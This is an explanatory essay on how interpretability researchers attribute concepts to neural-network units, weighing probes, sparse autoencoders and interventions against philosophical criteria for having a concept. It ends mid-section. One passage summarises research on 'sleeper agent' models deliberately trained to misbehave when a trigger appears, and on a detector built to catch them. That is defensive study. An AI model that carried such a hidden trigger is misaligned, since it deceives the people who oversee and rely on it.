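# Attributing Concepts to a Neural Network: Discrimination, Reference and Reification

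## How researchers read concepts off a neural network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for parts of a network that respond reliably to something a person can name, such as dogs, bridges or lies. When they find one, they often say that the network has the concept. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes to have a concept, and the same finding can support a weaker or a stronger reading of "has the concept".

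*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) describes a well-known example, a pattern of internal activity in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all the passages that activated the pattern most strongly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments activated it more weakly. The pattern also appeared in response to the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find the pattern.

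The researchers then forced the pattern to ten times the highest strength they had observed. The model normally replies that it has no physical form when asked about it, but now it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to the summary that Anthropic published with the paper. Anthropic also let the public try *Golden Gate Claude*, a version with the pattern turned up, for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

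That model is now several generations old. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), shows that researchers still use sparse autoencoders, the method behind the bridge result. They also use probes, studies of single neurons and newer tools that translate internal states into words. Work on single neurons continues, and in November Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing the insides of models, announced a collection of 8.6 million of them.

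### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. A list of two numbers, such as (1.5, 0.5), can be plotted as a point on graph paper. Similarly, an activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, which researchers call activation space.

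A direction in that space is an arrow from the origin. It may run along one axis and track a single number, or run at an angle to the axes and mix many numbers. The dot product w·h measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Researchers moved from single neurons to directions that combine several neurons because single neurons proved hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suggest explaining this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Much of the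 field also assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which the structure is curved or spread over several interacting parts.

### Finding a unit and naming it

The simplest way to label a unit, meaning a neuron, a direction or any other part of the network being interpreted, is to run the network over a large body of text, record the unit's activity at every token, and read the passages where it was most active. Whatever those passages have in common becomes the label. Either a person or another language model can do the reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces the use of language models for this to 2023 work on the neurons of GPT-2.

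A label made this way describes the examples at the top of the list and may fit few others. Templeton and colleagues therefore drew about a thousand examples from across the bridge unit's range and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each matched the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Examples that activated the unit strongly matched well, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the unit's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. This grading measures whether the bridge is present when the unit is active. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether the unit is active whenever the bridge is present, and they used the Wikipedia openings as a basic check.

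Researchers usually find a good label by testing their first guesses against new examples. In the same model, they found a unit that became active at a variable misspelt "rihgt" in Python code. The unit also responded to the same typo in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It stayed inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also responded to a division by zero, where nothing is misspelt, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. The researchers settled on the label "errors in code", but added that other units probably cover other kinds of error.

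Probing starts from the other end, with a property the researcher has chosen. She collects inputs with and without the property, records the activation for each, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. In its usual linear form the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and g turns the sum into a prediction. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

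In an invented example with two-number activations, a probe is trained to detect whether a text is about a dog, and training ends with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A sentence about a spaniel produces the activation (1.5, 0.5), so the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The usual choice of g for yes-or-no questions, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), turns 2 into a probability of 0.88. A sentence about a tax return produces (0.2, 1.4), which gives a sum of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. The weights w are also a direction in activation space, which makes them a candidate "dog direction".

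High accuracy shows that someone can read the property off the activation, but not that the network ever uses it. Sometimes the accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 92 per cent on real labels and 88 per cent on random ones, the network's own organisation accounts for very little of the result.

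A probe may perform very well for reasons other than detecting the concept it is named after. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The team built its detector from pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and answered no, then took the difference between the average activations. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The team explained that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many other directions would have separated them too. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the direction represents danger.

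A sparse autoencoder needs no chosen property. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary as it goes. The reconstruction of an activation h is

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where the d<sub>i</sub> are the dictionary's directions, called features, f<sub>i</sub>(h) is the strength of feature i, which is never negative, and b is a constant. Training minimises the loss

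$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\right]$$

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term charges for inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term charges for every bit of feature strength spent, at a rate λ that the researcher sets. Take the activation (1, 1). Two features along the axes can rebuild it at strength 1 each, for a charge of 2λ, while one diagonal feature of length 1 can rebuild it alone at strength 1.41, for 1.41λ. If the diagonal comes up often in the data, training favours giving it an entry of its own.

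This loss rewards economical description of the activations, without reference to bridges or any other subject matter. Researchers name each feature afterwards, using the passages that most activate it. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million entries, including the bridge feature. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

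The newest tools are trained to do the naming themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in a paragraph of English and another copy to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The paragraphs also contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that longer training can make the tool worse at some of the audits they care about, even though every test score improves early on.

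### Changing the activation and watching the output

All of these methods can end in a correlation between a property of the text and the activity of a unit. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function. In two worked examples, they found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active each feature was and how much the model's output changed when they removed it.

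Interventions address this directly. To remove a direction w from an activation, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

For the spaniel sentence, h·w is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the subtraction removes half of (2, −1) and leaves (0.5, 1). The dot product with w is now zero. The same procedure gives zero for every other sentence, so the probe can no longer distinguish sentences about spaniels from sentences about tax returns. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the altered activation. If the network gets worse at answering questions about dogs, it was using something that lay along w.

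Amplifying instead adds a multiple of the direction. For the bridge feature, the researchers split the activation at every token into the autoencoder's reconstruction and a remainder, set the feature to a fixed high strength in the reconstruction, and added the remainder back unchanged. They used the same method on the code-error feature. Setting it to three times its maximum on a correct program made the model produce a false error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the fault.

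These results show that the feature affects the output and doesn't merely correlate with it, because the researcher changed only the feature and the output changed. They also add to the evidence used for the label, because the label came from texts where the feature was active and the intervention was on texts where it was inactive.

These interventions have limits. Interesting effects usually required amplifying a feature outside the range the researchers had observed on ordinary text, so an amplified network is in an unusual state. At a hundred times the observed maximum, it typically produced nonsense. If removing a direction has no effect, that proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A direction that controls a behaviour also need not be the only one that does, as Barez and colleagues point out about the direction that governs whether a model refuses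 a request. Anthropic concluded from its interventions that the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The experiments do show that later layers respond to the bridge direction in a way that fits its label. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

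### What does the representing and what it represents

The word "feature" is ambiguous, which makes it easy to read too much into these results. In the 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, which set much of the field's vocabulary, "features are connected by weights", so a feature must be something inside the network. Elsewhere in the paper, neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are outside the network. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected these passages in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) and found the same ambiguity in a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, where a feature is sometimes the colour red and sometimes a direction in activation space.

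Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks, where a neuron or a direction is a vehicle, and a curve, a positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge is a content. The clearest usage is to keep "feature" for the vehicle and to name the content explicitly.

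Most of the methods above locate vehicles, the internal states that carry content. A sparse autoencoder can find a direction, and an intervention can show that the direction affects the output, while what it represents remains in dispute. Williams gives the example of a vision model that may represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The same unit would be active on ordinary photographs in either case.

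### Three claims about a network and dogs

"The network has the concept of a dog" can stand for any of three claims.

One claim is that the network discriminates dogs, meaning its internal states differ reliably between inputs with dogs and inputs without. Accurate probes and labels that score well are evidence for this.

Another claim is that the network has the concept of a dog, which depends on what counts as having a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. The bridge feature fits that definition well because it responds to the bridge in many languages and in photographs, but many philosophers would require more.

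The remaining claim is that the network represents dogs as individual objects. It would then represent two spaniels that look exactly alike as different dogs, and a spaniel seen on Monday and again on Friday as the same dog. A unit that is active whenever a dog is in view could behave identically whether the network is shown two lookalike spaniels or the same spaniel twice.

The claims lead to different predictions. Imagine a network that watches a kennel through a camera and has a unit that, in every test, is active exactly when a dog is in view. If the network only discriminates the dogs it was tested on, a fur rug may activate the unit and a hairless breed may not. If it has a concept by the standard of reuse across contexts, the unit should also respond to drawings of dogs and perhaps to written descriptions. Neither finding is enough to predict what will happen if the network has to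 make sure that each dog gets one dose of medicine. When one spaniel leaves the picture and its twin walks in, the right dose depends on whether the network registers a second dog or only more dog, and the tests so far would give the same results in either case.

A wrong label matters more when the label is "deception". Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different things. A feature that discriminates passages about lying from other text could trigger a false alarm on a novel about a swindler, yet fail to activate when the model misleads a user in bland prose. If the researchers had stopped at "typo" for the unit that responded to "rihgt", their label would have fit every example they had seen but wrongly predicted that the unit would respond to a spelling mistake in an English sentence.

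## Telling things apart and having a concept

Of the three claims, discrimination is the easiest to state exactly. The response that differs reliably between two classes of input may be a peck, a spoken word or the activity of a unit inside a network. One common measure takes an input x at random from class A and an input y at random from class B, and gives the probability that the response r is stronger to x:

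$$\rho = P\big(r(x) > r(y)\big)$$

A system that cannot tell A from B scores 0.5, and a perfect discriminator scores 1. Suppose a unit responds with strengths of 60, 40 and 10 to three pictures of dogs, and 30, 5 and 0 to three pictures without dogs. The dog picture gets the stronger response in eight of the nine possible pairs of a dog picture and a dogless one. The exception is the pair with strengths 10 and 30, so ρ is 8/9, or about 0.89. Statisticians call this number the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. MacDiarmid and colleagues graded their sleeper-agent detector on the same scale.

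The score depends only on the responses and the choice of inputs. Two systems can get the same score by relying on different properties of the inputs, and one may be able to use the distinction in many ways while the other cannot use it at all.

### Thermostats, parrots and pigeons

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. The thermostat would score close to 1 on a test set of cold and warm rooms, but hardly anyone would say it has the concept of cold. The philosopher Robert Brandom makes the same point with a lump of iron, which rusts in wet surroundings but not in dry ones. The iron thereby sorts its surroundings into two classes, so if reliable sorting were enough to have a concept, iron would have the concept of moisture.

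Brandom also imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot and a human observer might agree on every colour sample. But the human also understands that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that anything scarlet is red, while the parrot infers nothing from the words.

Some real parrots can do more. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) recounts Irene Pepperberg's tests of a parrot called Alex. Alex was asked whether objects were the same or different in a particular respect, such as colour or shape, and he answered correctly even with objects and colours that were new to the tests. A bird that had only linked red things to a sound could not do that, because the right answer depends on the question as well as the objects.

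The best-known evidence on animals without language comes from pigeons. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, describe an experiment that Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published in 1964. The pigeons saw hundreds of colour slides, and pecking a key earned food only if the slide showed a person. The people varied in number, distance, clothing and posture, and some were only partly visible. The pigeons reached high accuracy within a few sessions of 80 slides and also responded correctly to slides they had never seen.

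A later, larger study, *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976), reports three experiments with 11 pigeons. Four birds had to pick out pictures of trees, three had to pick out water, and four had to pick out one particular woman, who was photographed from time to time over about a year. There were 1,840 pictures for the tree experiment, 1,760 for water and 1,600 for the woman, and half of each set contained the target. In each daily session, a pigeon saw 80 slides in random order, for about 30 seconds each. Pecking at a target slide produced food at irregular intervals. Pecking at any other slide produced no food and could keep that slide on the screen for longer.

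After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten more with only new pictures and calculated ρ for each bird in each session. The birds' median scores averaged 0.853 for trees, 0.790 for water and 0.790 for the woman. The birds did about as well on these pictures as on the usual mixture of old and new ones, so they had not simply memorised the slides. They performed clearly better than chance in 103 of the 108 sessions with usable data.

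These scores are hard to explain by any one simple cue. Most of the birds in the relevant experiments correctly rejected pictures of a stalk of celery, a vine climbing a wall, the woman's husband wearing her scarf, and a different woman in her apartment. Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any visible element common to all the tree pictures. They concluded that one can describe the pigeons' behaviour better by what the pictures depict than by the patterns of light on the screen.

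The errors complicate this. At least three of the four birds responded wrongly to a picture of the woman's child, who sometimes appeared beside her in the target slides. The researchers also selected pictures they themselves found easy or hard. On the hard ones, nine of the eleven pigeons fell to roughly chance, which suggests that the birds were looking for something close to what people look for. But only four did better than usual on the easy ones. The researchers concluded only that the pigeons' classes partly matched human ones.

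Lea and Wills give reasons to expect the match is often looser than it looks. In one experiment they describe, pigeons told male faces from female ones largely by texture. In another, chickens had to sort patterns that differed in five equally informative ways. The chickens quickly came to rely on hue and barely used the other four properties, although they could use any of the five when it was the only one available. An animal can therefore score well on photographs while relying on a small part of what makes something a face or a tree.

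Later experiments greatly widened the range of categories. Wasserman, in *Conceptualization in pigeons*, reports that pigeons have sorted as many as 2,000 photographs from up to 16 categories without seeing any photograph twice. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, a review, lists experiments in which pigeons learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings and malignant from benign breast tissue. The tissue experiment is the clearest case of a gap between telling things apart and having a concept. A pathologist who calls a sample malignant expects the disease to spread and recommends treatment. A pigeon may classify every slide as she does without being able to do either.

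The experiment with the woman also doesn't show that the pigeons treated her as one individual. This is the stricter requirement that the philosopher W. V. Quine made central. As with the lookalike spaniels, the pigeons could have pecked in the same way if the photographs had shown identical twins.

### What more a concept might require

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) deliberately uses an undemanding criterion, on which having a concept means having certain abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Räz separates a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. Activations that group the right things together show that a network has the extension. The network has some of the meaning if it also represents relations to other concepts, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur.

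This criterion is attractive because researchers can test it without first settling the philosophy of mind, and there is evidence that networks partly meet it. Räz cites a network trained to classify scenes that developed a unit for aeroplanes while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. The drawback is that, by this criterion, a thermostat has the extension of "cold", at least over ordinary rooms. Räz also warns that researchers pick out concepts through sets of examples, and the same examples usually fit several concepts. The supposed aeroplane unit might instead respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

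Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom develops, held that having a concept requires being able to make inferences with it. To have the concept of red, one must be able to tell what follows from something's being red, what counts as a reason for thinking it is red, and what its being red rules out. The imaginary parrot lacks this ability. On this account, the pathologist's "malignant" is worth more than the pigeon's peck because other people can use it as a reason to operate.

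It is hard to say which inferences someone must be able to make to have a concept. If all of them are required, a chemist and a child don't share the concept of water, and nobody can acquire a first concept without acquiring many at once, a consequence Sellars accepted. If only some are required, we need a way to tell which, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Brandom's version also ties inference to a social practice in which speakers commit themselves to claims and answer for them, so infants and most animals don't count as having concepts.

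Gareth Evans's 1982 criterion, the generality constraint, holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that Rex is hungry and that Fido is asleep must be able to think that Rex is asleep. The argument for the constraint is that thinking "Rex is hungry" draws on two abilities, one for thinking about Rex and one for thinking about hunger, and separate abilities should work in other combinations. A creature that could use them only in this combination would have a single response to hungry Rex, without a concept of either Rex or hunger.

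People do not recombine everything, though. Probably no one can think that the number seven is asleep, and Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense. Animals may also combine some representations and not others. Boge draws on Elisabeth Camp's version of the constraint, which can be met by degrees. Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. This pattern is a reason to think the dog represents the individuals separately from the roles. Camp also requires that the animal be able to use its representations when the things they stand for are absent.

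Donald Davidson proposed a criterion that is harder to test. He argued that to have a concept is to classify things while understanding that one may have classified them wrongly. Otherwise we would have to credit butterflies and olive trees with concepts, since they too respond differently to different conditions. He used surprise as an example. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty realises that his belief was false, which is more than moving from one state to another. A thermostat that responds to a match held under it has no such understanding, though an observer can call its response a mistake.

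Davidson concluded that only creatures with language have concepts, which many people take as a reason to reject the criterion. A toddler who calls a fox a dog and stops when corrected seems to have some concept of a dog well before she has the concept of a false belief.

In 1991, Colin Allen and Marc Hauser tried to find a criterion for having a concept that an animal without language could meet. Their example was the ant, which carries dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. Ants will also carry out a live, struggling ant daubed with the acid. So they discriminate corpses very well under natural conditions but have no concept of death. Allen and Hauser proposed that an animal with a concept has an internal representation that doesn't depend on one perceptual cue and that can guide many kinds of behaviour.

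Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that the leading theories of concepts were made for creatures with language. They argued that without language, it is unclear what "concept" adds to a list of the discriminations an animal can make. Appealing to an internal representation doesn't help much unless someone can say what gives the representation its content. Allen later made a more testable proposal, that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it systematically discriminates some Xs from other things, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and can learn to discriminate better as a result. Like Davidson, Allen gives error a central role, but he requires only a capacity that shows in behaviour. His proposal doesn't fully answer Chater and Heyes, since an animal might detect its errors by a second discrimination, such as noticing that the food did not come.

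### Testing networks against the criteria

These criteria were all designed for whole creatures, but interpretability researchers usually study one unit at a time. A person can have the concept of a dog without any of her neurons having it. Any current language model will write that scarlet things are red and that a dog is an animal, and it can freely combine familiar subjects and predicates. Its output is good evidence of inference and recombination, whatever one thinks about its grasp of error. But this evidence doesn't support a label on a particular unit until someone shows that the unit helps produce that output.

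In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick wrote four tests based on conditions for concepts that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1998. The name comes from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small part of a program. Lovering and Pavlick do not claim that Fodor's theory is the right standard, and they regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting it.

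They generated simple images in 18 classes with nonsense names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, has smooth-edged ovals in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks, three of which were pretrained on large collections of pictures. To decide whether a network "has" a concept such as horizontal, they started with discrimination, training a linear probe on the network's activations. They then tested whether what the probe found met further conditions.

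The grounding test checked whether the network assigned the right names when only the relevant property of an image changed. The networks scored about 98 per cent. Lovering and Pavlick then made the task harder by giving nearly every training example of a class the same colour, so that 99 per cent of daxes might be red. On new images where colour no longer helped, the pretrained networks still scored about 75 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

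Another test measured whether the network represents "vertical" the same way when it is combined with different shapes and edges. The researchers trained the probe to tell layouts apart using only smooth ovals, for example, then tested it on classes with other shapes or edges. The probe was about 75 per cent accurate when trained on a single combination of shape and edge, and more accurate when trained on several. This test resembles the generality constraint, because the representation of layout has to work in combinations the probe wasn't trained on. But it is a modest version, with eight simple properties and no subjects or predicates.

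To test modularity, they removed the information about one property from the activation, much as one removes a direction. If they removed the information about layout, the probe for layout should fail while the probes for shape and edge still work. The networks largely passed this test too.

All five networks failed the causal test, which required that removing layout stop a classifier that names the whole image from telling a dax from a class that differs only in layout. After the researchers removed layout, the classifier still told the two apart far better than chance. The probe could no longer read layout from the part of the activation that supposedly held it, but the classifier was getting the same information from somewhere else. Removing more directions damaged everything, including the properties the researchers had meant to leave alone.

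Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" and also represent the whole combination separately, using only the combination to name the image. They found mixed evidence for this across the layers. The simple properties became readable before the combinations, as the idea predicts, but the probes and the classifier mostly made their mistakes on different images until the final layer. The removal method may also be at fault, since it erased only what a linear probe can use. The experiment does show that a probe can generalise to new combinations, and isolate a property cleanly, without having found what the classifier relies on.

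In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing it must remove or alter the concept's effect on the model's predictions (functional role). Freiesleben argues that the evidence for single units that meet both conditions is weak.

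Much of that evidence comes from network dissection, the method behind the aeroplane unit. The method compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region that people have labelled as a concept, such as an aeroplane. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. A unit needed a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector for a concept, and the best examples shown reached about 0.3. Only about a quarter of the concepts tested matched any unit in the network that the method's inventors considered most interpretable, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

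Freiesleben cites a follow-up on the units' functional role, in which removing units reduced accuracy on the affected classes by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because if the units share a function, removing all of them may reduce accuracy much more than removing any one. The results are evidence against a single unit representing the concept, but a group of units might still represent it. Freiesleben also thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use.

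Boge accepts that units can do much of what concepts do, but he calls them functional concept proxies rather than concepts. Something is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as the concept in all of those tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. The definition is permissive. When a reviewer asked whether an automatic door has a functional concept proxy for a person, Boge answered that it presumably does, because its designers built it that way. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies that nobody designed.

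Boge's main example is an image generator that David Bau and colleagues studied in 2018. When they switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the generated pictures. This shows that the units play a causal role, which a probe alone would not show. But other units in the same network produced greyish-violet smudges in bedrooms, and the network handled these smudges the same way it handled beds. A person who has the concept of a bed would not learn that bedrooms contain smudges. Boge concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels occur together and that nothing in it meant "bed".

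One could reply that the network had a concept of a bed but still made some visual errors. Boge answers that attributing a concept is justified when it explains successful behaviour, and that correlations between pixels explain this behaviour just as well. This is persuasive for a generator that only produces bedrooms. It is weaker for a system that can also answer questions about beds, recognise them in drawings and say that people sleep in them, because such a system would have a wide range of successes and only a few visual errors. Boge expected something like this and wrote that attributing real concepts could be much easier to defend for systems with several kinds of input.

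Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have reached that point, at least in part. They describe understanding as grasping connections and distinguish several levels of it. At the level they call conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that links the different ways one thing can appear. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which they consider both sensitive and specific to the bridge. They also cite a 2025 example, a feature for eyes that is active on the word "eye" in several languages, on the colon in a typed smiley face, and on lines of code that draw an eye.

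They concede that sensitivity and specificity are not enough. Any system that compresses its data efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world. In their view, the bridge feature goes beyond correlation because amplifying it changes what the model writes. They call this a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, which is a more careful claim than saying the model understands the bridge as people do.

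This is a good argument that the bridge feature satisfies Freiesleben's two conditions better than the old image units did. It is less clear that the feature satisfies the other conditions. Beckmann and Queloz place factual connections, such as the link between Michael Jordan and being a basketball player, at a higher level that they call state-of-the-world understanding. Sellars would say that having a concept at all requires some connections of that sort. The pigeons also showed that they could give one response to varied appearances when they picked out the woman from the front and from behind, indoors and out. The bridge feature differs from the pigeon case mainly in adding causal evidence.

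Beckmann and Queloz argue that training can give an internal state the function of representing something, so that its activity in response to anything else counts as a mistake. That would make mistakes possible, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise one, which is what Davidson and Allen ask for. They also mention in passing some more relevant findings from 2025, of features that track how confident a model is in its answer or in its knowledge of a person or thing. A model that used such a feature to catch and correct its own misclassifications would come close to meeting Allen's criterion.

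Most of these results come from older networks and tell us little about how a current model would do. Lovering and Pavlick's networks date from 2022 or earlier, and the units that Freiesleben and Boge discuss are mainly from image networks of 2017 and 2018. The causal test in particular would be worth repeating on a current model. Researchers would find the feature for a property, remove it, and check whether the model loses the ability to use that property in combinations, inferences and corrections while keeping its other abilities.

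The table below compares the most basic kind of result, a unit or probe with a high ρ on new inputs, against each criterion.

| Criterion | Does the result meet it? | What else would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the right things together (extension) | Yes, for the kinds of input in the test | Good scores on more varied inputs |
| Some relations to other concepts (meaning, on the undemanding view) | No | Signs that the network links "cat" with "animal" or "fur" |
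| Inferential role (Sellars, Brandom) | No | Correct conclusions and exclusions that depend on the unit; for Brandom, also a place in a practice of giving reasons |
| Generality constraint (Evans) | No | Free recombination of subjects and predicates |
| Grasp of possible error (Davidson) | No | An understanding that a classification can be false |
| Independence from any one cue, with many uses (Allen and Hauser) | No, though varied inputs help with the first half | Success without the usual cues, in several kinds of task |
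| Detecting one's own errors and learning from them (Allen) | No | Self-correction followed by better discrimination |
| Coactivation and functional role | Coactivation only | A matching change in predictions after removing or altering the unit |
| The four tests based on Fodor | No, though it is a first step towards grounding | Success in new combinations, clean removal, and a matching loss in the output |

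## When a label is mistaken for a part of the model

A researcher who applies any of these criteria to a feature assumes that the feature is part of the network, but it could be a by-product of the method she used to find it. Treating an abstraction or a label as a thing present in the system being studied is a reification error, from the Latin *res*, "thing". For example, a town's average household size may be 2.4 people, and that number may be accurate and useful, but no household in the town has 2.4 people. Quine used "reification" for something that is not an error, the step by which a speaker comes to treat the world as containing objects.

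### Gould's charge against general intelligence

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns intelligence tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman and later Cyril Burt summarised these correlations with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few underlying variables. They called the leading one *g*, for general intelligence, and treated it as a single thing that caused people to do well or badly.

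In *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this mistake reification. Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht retell his argument in *Reify This*, a June 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter. Anyone can calculate a leading component for any set of variables, even a mixture of facts about oak trees and boat speeds, so calculating one is no evidence that it corresponds to a cause.

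The arithmetic is simple when k tests all correlate with one another to the same degree r. The leading component then accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

For ten tests that correlate with one another at 0.3, the leading component accounts for 37 per cent of the variation. The formula doesn't depend on why the tests correlate. Suppose there is no general ability, only a thousand small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 300 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 90 skills, or 30 per cent of those each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.3. The leading component again accounts for 37 per cent of the variation, although it doesn't correspond to any single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman in 1916.

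A single ability behind every test would produce the same pattern, so the argument doesn't settle whether *g* exists. That would require a different kind of evidence, such as results from changing the supposed ability and checking whether all the scores change together.

### The same charge against features

Weatherby and colleagues describe the sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis. They accuse interpretability researchers of repeating Spearman's mistake by calling recurring patterns in a model's activations the model's concepts. Spearman had to interpret his factors himself, but a language model now supplies the labels, which the essay calls automated reification. Some of the labels are poor. One feature was active on the word "In", but its label described a space followed by a capital T or D. Weatherby and colleagues consider the Golden Gate Bridge feature a cherry-picked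 success.

Much of the analogy holds. Training an autoencoder on any activations will produce a dictionary of features, and once a feature has a name, people are tempted to cite it as the reason for what the model does.

The analogy fails in three places. First, Spearman could not increase *g* in a person and observe the effect, whereas Templeton and colleagues increased the bridge feature's activation and the model began to produce text about the bridge. Weatherby and colleagues see this as a starting point for controlling the model, not an interpretation of it. But this kind of control provides evidence about causes, which was missing for *g*.

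Researchers can also rotate a set of factors into a different set that fits the correlations equally well. An autoencoder allows less of this freedom because its loss penalises feature strength, and most rotations would increase the penalty. Researchers can also run an autoencoder on a randomised network, whereas they can't give an intelligence test to a person with a randomised brain. These differences make it possible to test the objection that features are labels mistaken for parts of the model.

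### Features found in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the scan that appeared to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from the study of neural networks and recommends running every method on a network with random weights as well as on the trained one.

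Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and on versions of those models with random parameters. They took some of the random versions from before training began and made others by replacing the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token had a different input each time.

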